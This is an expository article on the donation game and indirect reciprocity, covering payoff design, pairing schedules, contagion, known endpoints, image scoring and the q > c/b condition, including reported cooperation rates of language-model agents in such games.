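# The Donation Game and Indirect Reciprocity: Payoffs, the Cost-Benefit Condition and What the Game Isolates

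## What the donation game is and what question it asks

The donation game is a simple model of helping. Biologists, economists and computer scientists use it to study why anyone would help a stranger who will never be able to return the favour. Each round has two players, a donor and a recipient, and only the donor makes a choice. Helping costs the donor c and gives the recipient a larger benefit b, so b > c > 0. If the donor refuses, both players get zero.

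Researchers normally set the game in a large population and randomly pick a new donor and recipient each round. The same person is therefore sometimes a donor and sometimes a recipient. The payoffs can be money in a laboratory, points in a computer program, or fitness (roughly, expected number of offspring) in an evolutionary model.

Take b = 3 and c = 1. One encounter then has two possible outcomes:

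| The donor | Donor's payoff | Recipient's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The donor does better by 1 if she refuses, whoever the recipient is and whatever the rest of the population does, yet each act of help adds 2 to the total payoff. Suppose a hundred players each take one turn as donor and one as recipient. If all of them help, each ends with 3 − 1 = 2. If nobody helps, each ends with 0. If ninety-nine help and one refuses, the refuser ends with 3, and the player she turned away ends with −1 because he helped someone but received no help.

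Game theorists call this a social dilemma, and *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) introduces the game in the same way, as one in which a donor who plays only once is better off refusing. When two players decide simultaneously whether to help each other, the game becomes a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The literature usually writes "cooperate" for helping and "defect" for refusing, or C and D. Experimenters often call the game the helping game, as Engelmann and Fischbacher did in the title of a 2009 experiment, and "donor game" is also common.

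### Who returns the favour

Refusing gives the higher payoff in a single encounter, so any reason to help has to come from later encounters. The older and more familiar reason is direct reciprocity, which means helping someone because that person may return the help. *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (Trivers, 1971) made this a standard explanation in biology, with examples ranging from animals that clean other animals to human friendship and exchange.

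Sugden (2005), in a later edition of *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, imagines an English and an American academic who have swapped houses for an exchange visit. Each would like to throw a party in the other's house on the last night and leave the stains behind. If they expect to swap again next year, direct reciprocity gives each a reason to hold back, but that reason disappears if they will never deal with each other again. Even then, the Englishman has a reason to behave if whoever next lends him a house will first ask around about how he left the last one. This is indirect reciprocity, which means helping, or refraining from harm, because others will learn of it and treat you better.

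The biologist Richard Alexander distinguished direct from indirect reciprocity by who returns the donor's help. In indirect reciprocity, he wrote in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), "the return is expected from someone other than the recipient of the beneficence". If A helps B, direct reciprocity means that B then helps A, while indirect reciprocity means that C, who saw A help B, later helps A.

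With the numbers above, helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 today. If she will be a recipient once in the future, she gains on average when the good name she earns by helping raises her chance of receiving 3 by more than one third, which is c/b. Most of the conditions for cooperation in this field refine that comparison.

The term "indirect reciprocity" is sometimes also used for a different behaviour, in which B receives help from A and then helps C, and nobody's reputation plays any part. Sigmund (2015), in *The basis of morality*, gives the example of holding a door open for the next person after someone has held it open for us. Stevens and Duque (2016) reserve the name "generalized reciprocity" for this behaviour, which is a separate subject with its own experiments. The adjectives "upstream" and "downstream" are more confusing, because their meaning varies between papers. Sigmund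 (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, uses "up-stream" for the kind of reciprocity that works through reputation, while other authors use it for the kind in which help is passed on.

### Where the idea came from

People have long observed that others help partly for the sake of their good name. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that praise and blame from other people strongly influence the human motive to give aid. Modern work on the idea starts with Trivers, whose 1971 paper mentioned a "generalised altruism" involving third parties. The sentence that later authors quote from it describes a person who has received help and then helps somebody else, as in the door example. Trivers did not write plainly of helpers who may get their return from third parties until his 1985 book *Social Evolution*.

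Alexander coined the term "indirect reciprocity". He avoided "generalized reciprocity" because the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had already used that phrase for one-way giving, such as a mother nursing her child. In Alexander's account, indirect reciprocity depends on reputation and status, and members of a group continually assess one another. He even equated moral systems with systems of indirect reciprocity.

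Alexander was less definite about the mechanism. One of his two sketches was a circle in which A helps B, B helps C and C helps A. Boyd and Richerson modelled such circles in 1989 and concluded that they work only when they are small, closed and long-lasting. In the other sketch, C sees A help B and later helps A, after which A helps C. That last step is direct reciprocity, and Alexander included it because he regarded indirect reciprocity as what direct reciprocity becomes when there is an interested audience.

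Economists had meanwhile been working on the similar problem of how a whole community can discipline a cheat whose victim will never meet him again. Sugden contributed the notion of good standing in the first edition of his book in 1986. Everyone starts in good standing and keeps it by helping others who are in good standing. A player who refuses to help someone in bad standing also keeps it. In the version for two players who meet repeatedly, which FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality* quotes, a player who wrongly defects loses good standing and regains it by cooperating in one later round. Sugden's group version differs from the donation game because in each round one randomly chosen player needs help and all the others can contribute.

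Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in the companion papers *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* and *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave the idea the form that most later work has kept. They drew donors and recipients at random from a population. If the donor helped, the donor lost c and the recipient gained b; otherwise both got zero. Two players were so unlikely to meet again that repayment played no role. Each player had a public score that rose by one after helping and fell by one after refusing, and donors looked at the recipient's score before deciding. The second paper reduced the scores to two, good and bad.

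They knew that this was cruder than Sugden's standing, because a player who refused to help a known defector lost points like any other refuser. They thought that standing came closer to how human communities work. They defended the cruder rule because it is less demanding for players and still works, whereas standing is prone to errors of perception. An onlooker may mistake a justified refusal for an unjustified one, and the mistake can spread.

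### The basic vocabulary

A network of travellers who put each other up for free illustrates most of the game's terms. The host is the donor, who gives up an evening and washes the sheets. The guest is the recipient, who saves the price of a hotel. They live far apart and will not meet again, so a host who wants a bed abroad has to get one from another member.

A *reputation* is the label that others attach to a player and act on. In the travellers' network it is the mark on a member's profile. In most models it has only two values, good and bad. *Reciprocity and Reputation* connects the everyday sense of the word with gossip, which is information passed by word of mouth from people who saw something to people who did not.

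An *assessment rule* determines which label a donor gets after observers have seen what the donor did. "Anyone who turns a guest away gets a bad mark" is an assessment rule. Researchers sort these rules by how much information they use:

- A first-order rule depends only on the donor's action, as in the example just given. Sigmund classes eBay's ratings here, because they add up customers' satisfaction without regard to the reputation of the customers themselves.
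- A second-order rule depends on the recipient's reputation as well. "Anyone who turns a guest away gets a bad mark, unless the guest had a bad mark already" is of this kind, and so is Sugden's standing in its group version.
- A third-order rule also depends on the donor's own earlier reputation. The network might excuse the refusal of a bad guest only when the host had a good mark to begin with.

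An *action rule* determines whether a donor helps, given the reputations involved. The usual rule is "host anyone with a good mark". A member could also consider her own mark and host anyone while it is bad, to clear it quickly.

A *social norm* is an assessment rule together with an action rule. In the network, the assessment rule is how members judge hosts, and the action rule is how hosts choose guests. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* and *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) define the term this way, but *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) and *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) use it for the assessment rule alone. Two papers that name the same norm may therefore have tested different things.

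Nearly every study includes three strategies. ALLC always helps, like the member who hosts whoever asks. ALLD never helps, like the member who sleeps on other people's sofas but never hosts anyone. The discriminator helps only recipients in good standing, like the host who reads a guest's profile before deciding. Discriminators are also called conditional cooperators, reciprocators, or players of Observer Tit For Tat, a name taken from the repeated-game strategy of copying the partner's last move. Unlike a Tit For Tat player, who reacts to what the partner did to him, a discriminator reacts to what the recipient did to others.

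A norm or strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once everyone follows it, any rare deviant is worse off. This assumes that successful behaviour spreads, because successful players leave more offspring or because others copy them. Suppose all the travellers host guests with good marks and give a bad mark to anyone who turns such a guest away. A member who starts refusing saves an evening each time, but then nobody will host her. If the lost beds outweigh the saved evenings, her behaviour will not spread.

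A stable population is not necessarily doing well. In a network where nobody hosts, a lone host would host others and get nothing back, so ALLD is stable too. Stability also has a definite meaning only when the possible deviants are specified. Sigmund points out that the best-known stability results for assessment rules cover deviants who act differently but judge by the same rule as everyone else, and that these results do not rule out a successful invasion by people who judge differently.

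### Why researchers use so bare a game

Real reputations are more complicated than those in the donation game. A seller's rating on a trading site reflects the goods, the price, the delivery and the buyer's mood, and some buyers will return. The game removes these complications. The donor chooses once between two options, an observer sees that action, and the only remaining question is how the observer should judge it.

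*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), which trains learning agents on the donation game, attributes the game's standing as the field's benchmark to its simplicity. The paper compares it with the trust game, in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the sum grows on the way, and the trustee decides how much to send back. The trust game has two decisions and mainly tests whether the trustee will honour the investor's trust. In a game with more complicated payoffs, it would be hard to tell whether players had responded to reputations or to the conflict in the payoffs themselves. The donation game reduces this problem because its payoffs depend only on the benefit b and the cost c.

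Leaving out direct reciprocity makes the game less realistic. Nowak and Sigmund called the omission an idealisation, because both kinds of reciprocity occur together in human communities. Sigmund later described models that isolate indirect reciprocity as artificial devices, good for thought experiments but far from reality, and doubted that Alexander would have found them useful for evolutionary biology. The objection matters if the game is taken as a description of a village or marketplace, but much less if it is used to compare assessment rules, because the artificiality makes a clean comparison possible.

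Suppose a host with a good mark gets a request from a notorious freeloader. Under the first-order rule, she gets a bad mark if she refuses, and other hosts will then turn her away, so her best course is to host everybody. But if all hosts do this, freeloaders always get a bed and the incentive to host disappears. A second-order rule that excuses her refusal removes the problem, but observers then have to know the freeloader's reputation, which may itself depend on the reputations of the people he turned away, and so on.

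Even observers who know all this must decide whether a host who takes the freeloader in deserves credit for her generosity or blame for supporting him. With two labels, there are eight situations to judge (the donor helped or refused, the recipient was good or bad, and the donor was good or bad beforehand). Observers can judge the donor good or bad in each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. Combined with the 16 possible action rules, they give 4,096 strategies. Sigmund remarks that most of these are nonsensical, and much of the theory since 2004 has tried to find which of the others can keep a population helping.

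## Setting the payoffs and the pairing so that only reputation can pay

The designer of a donation game has to choose b and c and decide who meets whom. A poor choice of either can lead players to help for reasons unrelated to reputation, or to refuse even though reputations work as intended.

### Why most conditions depend only on b/c

Suppose Ann will have five turns as donor and five as recipient. Others help her on four of her turns as recipient if she always helps, and on one if she never does. Always helping costs her 5c and brings her an extra 3b, so she gains by helping if 3b > 5c, or b/c > 5/3.

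A player who helps h times and receives help r times earns br − ch. The more generous of two players therefore earns more if b/c is greater than the extra help she gives divided by the extra help she receives. Only the ratio of b to c matters, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change the comparison. Adding the same amount to every player's total doesn't change it either. Nowak and Sigmund simplified their equations this way, subtracting ALLD's payoff from everyone's so that ALLD always earned zero. The conditions for evolutionary stability also depend on b/c, because they compare a deviant's payoff with everyone else's.

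A researcher can therefore fix c = 1 and vary b. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations used a b/c ratio of 10. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a ratio of 5 for large-language-model agents. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups* (Phelps, 2016) simulated groups of up to ten agents at a ratio of 10, then at 3.5 to see whether the results held.

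A benefit-to-cost ratio of 10 is a lenient test. Nowak and Sigmund calculated that at this ratio, if everyone knows everyone's score, discriminators need only about 1.2 rounds per lifetime to resist defectors. An assessment rule that supports helping under these conditions may fail when b is only twice c, so a study that compares rules should include some low ratios.

### When the absolute amounts matter

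The ratio of benefit to cost determines which strategy earns more, but how fast that strategy spreads depends on how a simulation converts payoffs into offspring or imitation.

In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, players had offspring in proportion to their payoffs. A player with 2 points left twice as many as a player with 1 point, and multiplying both totals by ten would not change this. But if both had 10 more points, for totals of 12 and 11, the first would leave only 9% more. Selection would then be weaker, and chance and mutation would have more influence on which strategies survive.

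Many other simulations let one player copy another with a probability that depends on the difference d between their payoffs, commonly 1/(1 + e^(−sd)), where s is the strength of selection. Adding a constant to every payoff leaves this probability unchanged, but multiplying every payoff by a constant changes it. With s = 1 and d = 1, a player copies one with a higher payoff with a probability of 73%. If b and c are both ten times larger, d is 10 and copying is almost certain. A paper that uses this formula therefore has to report b, c and s, because b/c alone does not determine the outcome.

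Negative totals are a problem when offspring are proportional to payoffs, because nobody can have fewer than zero. Nowak and Sigmund therefore added 0.1, the cost of helping, to both players' payoffs in each interaction. A donor who helped then got 0, a donor who refused got 0.1, and a recipient got 1.1 with help and 0.1 without. Because they drew pairs at random, some players had more interactions and collected more of these bonuses. This adds some noise to the payoffs but favours no strategy.

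In experiments with people or language models, an endowment serves the same purpose. A participant who may have to help ten times before anyone helps her must start with at least 10c, since experimenters can hardly collect money from people who end below zero.

Endowments can also leak information if players see each other's balances. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, all agents start with the same amount, helping costs 1, receiving help brings 5, and each agent is a donor at most four times. The donor sees the recipient's balance. A balance 4 units above the starting amount can only mean that the recipient has received help once and given it once, while a balance 5 units above it means that the recipient has received help once and never given any. The donor can therefore work out how often the recipient has helped, even in the condition that is supposed to contain no reputation information.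 The leak probably did little harm, since most of the models never helped in that condition, but hiding the balances would easily prevent it.

### Two donations make a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players each act once as donor to the other, and each decides without knowing the other's choice. A player pays c if she helps and receives b if the other helps. Her payoffs are as follows, with the values for b = 3 and c = 1 in parentheses:

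| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | b − c (2) | −c (−1) |
| She refuses | b (3) | 0 (0) |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if both refuse. The standard labels for the four payoffs are R (reward, b − c), S (sucker's payoff, −c), T (temptation, b) and P (punishment, 0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S.

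The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma because its payoffs are additive. A player gains c by refusing, whatever the partner does. Refusing raises her payoff from b − c to b if the partner helps, and from −c to 0 if the partner refuses. This property is also called "equal gains from switching".

Economists usually describe a prisoner's dilemma with two other numbers, g and l. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and the payoff for mutual defection to 0. A player who defects against a cooperator then gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l. To put the donation game on this scale, divide all four payoffs by b − c:

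- Mutual help becomes (b − c)/(b − c) = 1, and mutual refusal stays at 0.
- Refusing a helper becomes b/(b − c) = 1 + c/(b − c), so g = c/(b − c).
- Helping a refuser becomes −c/(b − c), so l = c/(b − c).

Hence g = l = c/(b − c) in every donation game. With b = 3 and c = 1, both equal 0.5. The two-way version in Zhu and colleagues' experiment has payoffs of 4, 5, −1 and 0, which gives g = l = 0.25. Conversely, a prisoner's dilemma with g = l is a donation game with b/c = 1 + 1/g. Heller and Mohlin call g = l a "knife-edge" case because their results for g > l and g < l are opposite, so a result for the donation game may not hold for other payoffs.

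In the two-way version, both players must choose at the same time. If Ann decided first and Bob saw her choice before making his own, he could repay her immediately, which is direct reciprocity.

### Changing partners

Payoffs cannot distinguish direct from indirect reciprocity. Nowak and Sigmund compared two populations. In the first, ALLC, ALLD and Tit For Tat players keep the same partner and continue with probability one half after each round. In the second, ALLC, ALLD and discriminators play two rounds, changing partners between them. The strategies spread according to the same equations in both, so someone who saw only the rise and fall of helping could not tell which population it came from.

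It is the pairing that has to rule out direct reciprocity. The argument has four steps:

1. Ann can help Bob at a cost of c.
2. If only Bob learns what she did, only he can treat her differently because of it.
3. If Bob will never be a donor to Ann again, his opinion of her cannot affect her payoff.
4. Her later payoffs are then the same whether she helps or not, so she does better by c if she refuses.

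If the researcher now adds a public reputation, later donors can also react to what Ann did, and any new incentive to help comes from that reputation. Step 2 has an exception, contagion, which the next subsection covers.

The simplest way to keep partners from meeting again is to draw pairs at random from a large population. Nowak and Sigmund's main example has 125 pairings among 100 players, who form 4,950 possible pairs. This leaves little room for direct reciprocity. If Ann helps Bob in the first pairing, they can expect 124/4,950, or about 0.025, further meetings. Bob is the donor in half of these, so on average he has about 0.0125 chances to return her help. Even if he would always return it and would never help her otherwise, her expected benefit is 0.0125b, or 0.0125 when b = 1. Helping costs her 0.1, eight times as much.

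The expected number of meetings per pair is the average number of interactions per player divided by the number of other players (here 2.5/99). Reporting this number is more informative than saying that the population was large. In another of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, 20 players had 200 pairings, so each pair met about once on average. Their simulated players had no strategy for returning favours to a particular partner, but people in the same design could return them.

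In Phelps's simulations with ten agents and 13 interactions, each pair met 0.3 times on average, and replacing ALLC with Tit For Tat players made almost no difference to how the population evolved. With 100 interactions, each pair met 2.2 times on average. Tit For Tat was then more effective, ALLD took over from fewer starting points, and neither Tit For Tat nor the discriminators dominated the other.

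A fixed schedule can exclude repeat meetings. In a round-robin, everyone meets everyone else once. Zhu and colleagues used nine agents and 36 rounds with one pair in each, enough for each possible pair to meet once. The schedule should include each pair only once, regardless of roles. Lin and colleagues compare many round-robins, where direct reciprocity is possible, with a single round-robin, where they intend to exclude it. Their round-robins use ordered pairs, so "Ann gives to Bob" and "Bob gives to Ann" are separate entries. Two agents can therefore meet twice with their roles reversed, and only the restriction that agents act on reputations keeps them from repaying each other.

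Hiding names helps when repeat meetings are unavoidable, but a donor may still recognise someone she has met before if the screen shows the recipient's full history. A label of good or bad reveals much less about who the recipient is.

With random draws, about 8% of the players in Nowak and Sigmund's main example never play. A player with two interactions has only a one in four chance of being a donor first and then a recipient, the only order in which others can punish her for refusing to donate. Alternating the roles, as Zhu and colleagues do, gives every player the same number of turns in each role and makes payoffs depend less on luck.

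### What else can sustain helping

Even when no pair meets twice, players can have reasons to help that do not involve reputation.

Help can return to the donor through a chain, as in the loops that Boyd and Richerson modelled, where Ann helps Bob, Bob helps Carol and Carol helps Ann. They compared two strategies. In one, Ann keeps helping Bob as long as Carol keeps helping her. In the other, she keeps helping Bob as long as she sees him help Carol. The second works much better but is harder to carry out, because Ann has to observe Bob. Loops matter mainly when the researcher seats players in a ring or gives them fixed neighbours, and drawing new partners from a large population breaks them up. In the example with 100 players and 125 pairings, if Ann meets Bob in the first pairing, the expected number of three-step loops that later run from her through Bob and back is only about 0.008.

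**Contagious refusal.** Suppose everyone helps until someone refuses them, and from then on refuses everybody. If Ann refuses Bob, he refuses his next partner, that partner refuses another, and eventually the refusals reach Ann. If she cares enough about the future, this prospect can deter her from refusing Bob. Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community can sustain cooperation this way even when its members know only their own experience.

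Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, calculated when this works for 12 players who pair up at random in each round and play the two-way game with additive payoffs. The cost has to be low enough that starting a wave of refusals does not pay. It also has to be high enough that a player who has met a refusal prefers to go on refusing, rather than help in order to slow the wave down. Their figures give these ranges:

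| Probability of another round | c/b | b/c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 to 0.14 | 7.1 to 11.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 3.0 to 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 to 0.70 | 1.4 to 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.36 to 0.97 | 1.03 to 2.7 |

The example with b = 3 and c = 1 falls inside the range when the probability of another round is 0.9. A researcher who ran it with 12 players could see full cooperation without giving anyone access to reputations. Choosing a ratio outside the range does not remove the risk, because Ellison showed in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) that players who are patient enough can sustain cooperation with contagious punishments at any g and l. In the one-way game, only half the players decide in each round, so refusals spread more slowly and the figures are only a guide.

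The evidence that people behave like this is mixed. Duffy and Xie report that a 2009 experiment by Duffy and Ochs found that cooperation became the norm among fixed partners as they gained experience, but not among randomly matched strangers. Duffy and Xie's own experiment, again with populations of 12, found more cooperation when players met in groups of six than in pairs. That fits the theory, since refusals spread faster in larger groups. Heller and Mohlin argue that contagion fails once a few players in a large population are committed to a fixed behaviour. If some people always refuse, refusals spread whatever Ann does, so she has little reason not to refuse too. Ellison found his version robust to small amounts of noise, but occasional mistakes are a milder disturbance than players who never help.

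Contagion also limits a proof by Zhu and colleagues. They argue that if only the recipient sees the donor's action, refusing is the only equilibrium, because nobody else's behaviour can depend on that action. But a recipient who was refused can refuse others, and some of them may later meet the original donor. The conclusion follows only if the population is so large, or the schedule so arranged, that the effects of a refusal never reach the donor who made it.

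One simple schedule of this kind seats 20 people in two facing rows of ten. After each round, everyone in one row moves one seat to the right, and the person at the right end moves to the left end. In ten rounds, each person meets everyone in the opposite row once. When Ann meets Bob, her choice can influence him and the people he meets afterwards, but none of them will have met any of her later partners before she does. This rules out direct repayment, loops and contagion, but it allows only ten rounds.

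**Passing help on.** Some people help because someone has just helped them, and no pairing schedule prevents that. The researcher can avoid this by waiting until the end to tell players how often others helped them. If recipients have to report on donors during the game, she can instead compare donors who have just been helped with donors who have just been refused, when both face recipients of equal reputation.

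A donor may help because she cares about the recipient. If she values each point the recipient gains at a fraction a of a point of her own, she helps whenever ab > c, or a > c/b. At b/c = 3 she needs to value the recipient's points at more than a third of her own, and at b/c = 10 at more than a tenth. Helping can therefore increase with b/c even if nobody cares about reputation, so such an increase is weak evidence for indirect reciprocity.

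The remedy is a control condition with the same payoffs, pairing and length but no reputations. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, took a related approach, using one-shot and finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas to assess altruism and reputation building as explanations of cooperation. A one-shot game has no later rounds in which a good reputation could benefit a player.

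Zhu and colleagues tested language models with and without gossip about donors. Without gossip, GPT-4o mini, a chat model from OpenAI, still helped in 36% of encounters in the donation game and 91% in the two-way version, while the four reasoning models they tested, which work through a problem before answering, never helped in either. With gossip, GPT-4o mini helped in 99% of encounters in the donation game. If they had not run the control without gossip, a reader might have credited all of this help to reputation.

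### A known last round

The opposite fault is a known last round, which removes the incentive to help even when reputation works perfectly. A donor in that round refuses because a good reputation can no longer bring her any help. In the round before, everyone knows that donors in the last round will refuse whatever happens, so a good reputation is again worthless. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues prove that universal refusal is the only equilibrium in such a game, even if everyone sees everything.

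To isolate the effect of a known endpoint, they told some agents that the game would last exactly 36 rounds and others that it would continue indefinitely, but stopped both games after 36. With gossip in both conditions, the four reasoning models helped in 0 to 2% of encounters when they knew when the game would end, and in 69 to 100% when they did not. GPT-4o mini helped in 96% even when it knew.

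The usual remedy is random stopping. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability that the players know, so they can't tell during a round whether it is the last. A continuation probability of 0.9 gives ten rounds on average. Duffy and Xie used this method, which experimenters trace to Roth and Murnighan in 1978.

Evolutionary simulations have less of this problem, because their strategies often can't depend on the round number. Nowak and Sigmund analysed both games of a fixed length and games with a constant chance of another round, and helping could survive in both. If they had included a strategy that discriminates but refuses to help in the last round, it would have earned more than the ordinary discriminator in the fixed-length game.

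Random stopping is difficult to combine with a ban on repeat meetings, because a finite group runs out of new pairs. Zhu and colleagues told their agents that the game would continue indefinitely and that the same pair would never meet twice, which is impossible with nine agents. A larger group makes the conflict negligible. In a group of 101, each player has 100 possible partners, and if the continuation probability is 0.9, the chance of reaching the hundredth round is about 3 in 100,000.

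### What a study must report

- The values of b and c, and any endowment or constant added to the payoffs. For experiments with people, also what a point is worth in money.
- For simulations, the rule that turns payoffs into offspring or imitation, with the strength of selection and the mutation rate.
- Whether the game is one-way or two-way, and in the two-way version whether both players choose at the same time. If the payoffs are not additive, g and l.
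- The number of players, rounds and interactions per player, and how players get their roles.
- The matching rule and the expected number of meetings per pair, with the share in which the roles are reversed.
- Whether the effects of an action can reach the donor's later partners through other players.
- Everything a donor sees before choosing, including names, balances, histories and how others have treated her.
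- The stopping rule, and exactly what players were told about it.
- The rate of helping in a control condition without reputations, at each value of b/c.

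## When cooperation pays if donors are judged only by what they did

When a design rules out repayment, contagion and a known last round, a selfish donor helps only if a good reputation will bring her more than the c she gives up. How much it brings depends on how observers judge her. The simplest case is Nowak and Sigmund's first-order rule, image scoring. They studied it in a computer simulation and then in a smaller model with only two labels, which they could solve exactly.

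### The simulation

The public scores in the simulation run from −5 to +5, and newborns start at 0. A strategy is a number k, and a player helps anyone whose score is at least k. A player with k = −5 therefore helps everybody (ALLC), and a player with k = +6 helps nobody (ALLD). Strategies with k of 0 or less count as cooperative because they help newborns.

The main example has 100 players, 125 pairings per generation, b = 1 and c = 0.1, and starts from a random mix of strategies. After ten generations, k = −1, 0, +2 and +5 had become more common. After twenty, k = −4, −1 and 0 dominated. By generation 150 almost every player had k = 0, and by generation 166 all other strategies had died out. k = 0 is the strictest of the cooperative strategies, since it helps newcomers but refuses anyone with a negative score.

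This is one run without mutation. Such runs always end with a single strategy, which can also be a defecting one. Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperative strategies were more likely to win when there were more pairings per generation.

They then added mutation, so that one offspring in a thousand took a random strategy instead of its parent's, and raised the number of pairings to 300 per generation. The population no longer settled down, even over ten million generations. Long periods of helping alternated with short periods of defection. During the helping periods, most players had k = 0 or −1. Very generous strategies (k = −4 or −5) then gradually spread, defectors invaded, and strict discriminators eventually displaced the defectors. The helping periods lasted much longer when the simulation left out unconditional helpers.

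In another set of runs, donors could also consider their own score. Some strategies helped only if the recipient's score was high enough and the donor's own score was still low, on the idea that a player with a high score needn't raise it further. Others helped if either condition held, so that a player with a low score could raise it by helping anybody. Donors helped in 55 to 80% of encounters in these runs, depending on the type of strategy and on how much players knew about each other. When donors considered only their own score, they helped in less than 0.1% of encounters, because a high score brings no benefit if donors ignore the recipient's score.

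### What a good label is worth

In the smaller model, a player is good if she helped on her last turn as donor and bad if she refused, and everyone starts out good. In each round a player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient. Another round follows with probability w, so players have 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A share x of the population are discriminators and the rest are ALLD. A discriminator knows the recipient's label with probability q, and she helps unless she knows the recipient is bad.

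Nowak and Sigmund give a reason for that last assumption. They let discriminators differ in how readily they trust a stranger, and found that the more trusting ones spread whenever discriminators make up more than c/b of the population. Helping a stranger earns a good label like any other help, and with that many discriminators around, the label is worth more than c.

Nowak and Sigmund derived their conditions by tracking the labels from round to round and adding up each type's payoffs, but a shorter derivation gives the same result. Suppose Ann is now a donor.

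1. Helping costs her c.
2. Her choice sets her label until her next turn as donor, when a new choice replaces it. Nothing else about her future changes.
3. When Ann is a recipient, she meets a discriminator with probability x, and this discriminator knows her label with probability q. If the label is good, Ann gets b, and if it is bad, she gets nothing. In all other cases the label makes no difference. A good label is therefore worth bqx each time she is a recipient.
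4. Let T be the number of turns as recipient that Ann can expect before she is next a donor. Another round comes with probability w. Half the time she is then a recipient, which adds one turn and leaves her where she was. The other half she is a donor and the count stops. So T = (w/2)(1 + T), which gives T = w/(2 − w).

The value of a good reputation is the product of the last two steps:

Δv = bqx · w/(2 − w)

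Helping is worthwhile if Δv > c. With b = 1, c = 0.1, w = 0.9, q = 1 and x = 1, Ann can expect 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82 turns as recipient before her label changes, so her good label is worth 0.82, about eight times c.

### How many rounds and how many discriminators

Suppose first that everyone is a discriminator, so x = 1, and a single defector appears. She loses by refusing if bqw/(2 − w) > c. The fraction w/(2 − w) is always below 1, because even in a very long game Ann can expect only one turn as recipient between two turns as donor. So if bq is no larger than c, the inequality fails however long the game lasts. This gives the best-known result of the model:

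q > c/b

The probability of knowing a recipient's reputation must exceed the cost-to-benefit ratio. If it does, the game also has to be long enough. Write M for the average number of rounds, 1/(1 − w). Then w/(2 − w) = (M − 1)/(M + 1), and the inequality becomes bq(M − 1) > c(M + 1), or

M > (bq + c)/(bq − c)

With b = 1, c = 0.1 and q = 1, the minimum is 1.1/0.9, or about 1.2 rounds. At that length, more than 80% of players never get a second round. The risk of losing future help still deters refusal, because a player who refuses saves only 0.1 and can lose a benefit of 1, so a one-in-ten chance of losing it is enough. If discriminators know only half the labels, q = 0.5 and the minimum rises to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 rounds.

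Now suppose that only some players are discriminators. Setting Δv equal to c and solving for x gives the share at which helping just breaks even:

x = c(2 − w)/(bwq)

For q = 1, the threshold share of discriminators is c(2 − w)/(bw). With b = 1, c = 0.1 and w = 0.9, it is 0.11/0.9, or about 12%. Discriminators earn more than defectors and spread if their share is above this threshold, while defectors earn more and spread if it is below.

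At lower benefit-to-cost ratios the same formulas are more demanding:

| b/c | q | Minimum average number of rounds | Minimum share of discriminators at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 24% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 81% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.5 | impossible | impossible |

The condition q > c/b is therefore necessary but not sufficient. With b/c = 3 and q = 0.5, q is well above c/b, yet an average of ten rounds does not help discriminators who start as half of the population. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* also treats the condition as necessary and reports results consistent with it from a differently built model.

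A population of defectors is also stable, whatever q and w are, as in the travellers' network where nobody hosts. In the example with a 12% threshold, roughly a dozen discriminators would have to appear in a population of 100 before they did better than the defectors. A simulation that starts from an even mix of strategies may begin above this threshold, so it can show that helping survives without showing how it could begin. Runs that start from all defectors test whether helping can begin.

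How a study assigns roles also shifts the threshold a little. In a version of the model where everyone is both donor and recipient in every round, a player gets exactly one turn as recipient before her label changes, provided there is another round. T is then w instead of w/(2 − w), and Nowak and Sigmund get a minimum share of c/(wb) when all labels are known. With w = 0.9, the minimum share is 11% instead of 12% at b/c = 10, and 56% instead of 61% at b/c = 2.

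*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* gives the matching result for programs that learn from their own payoffs. Under image scoring, discriminating is stable if and only if γq > c/b, where γ is the discount factor, the weight a learner gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. Here γ takes the place of w in the version with both roles. But the learners in this analysis always refuse bad recipients and only have to learn what to do with good ones, so the condition does not show whether they would learn to refuse.

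### Relatives, repeat partners and strangers

The inequality q > c/b has the same form as Hamilton's rule, r > c/b, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton developed in the 1960s to explain why animals help their relatives. Here r is the relatedness of the two animals, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. A gene that makes its carrier help can spread if the recipient is likely enough to carry the same gene. Nowak and Sigmund pointed out the parallel, with acquaintance taking the place of relatedness. Direct reciprocity has a similar condition, w > c/b, where w is the probability that the same two players will meet again.

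| Mechanism | Condition | What the probability stands for | Can a few helpers spread among defectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b | The recipient carries the donor's gene for helping | Yes |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | The same two players meet again | No |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | A donor knows the recipient's reputation | No |

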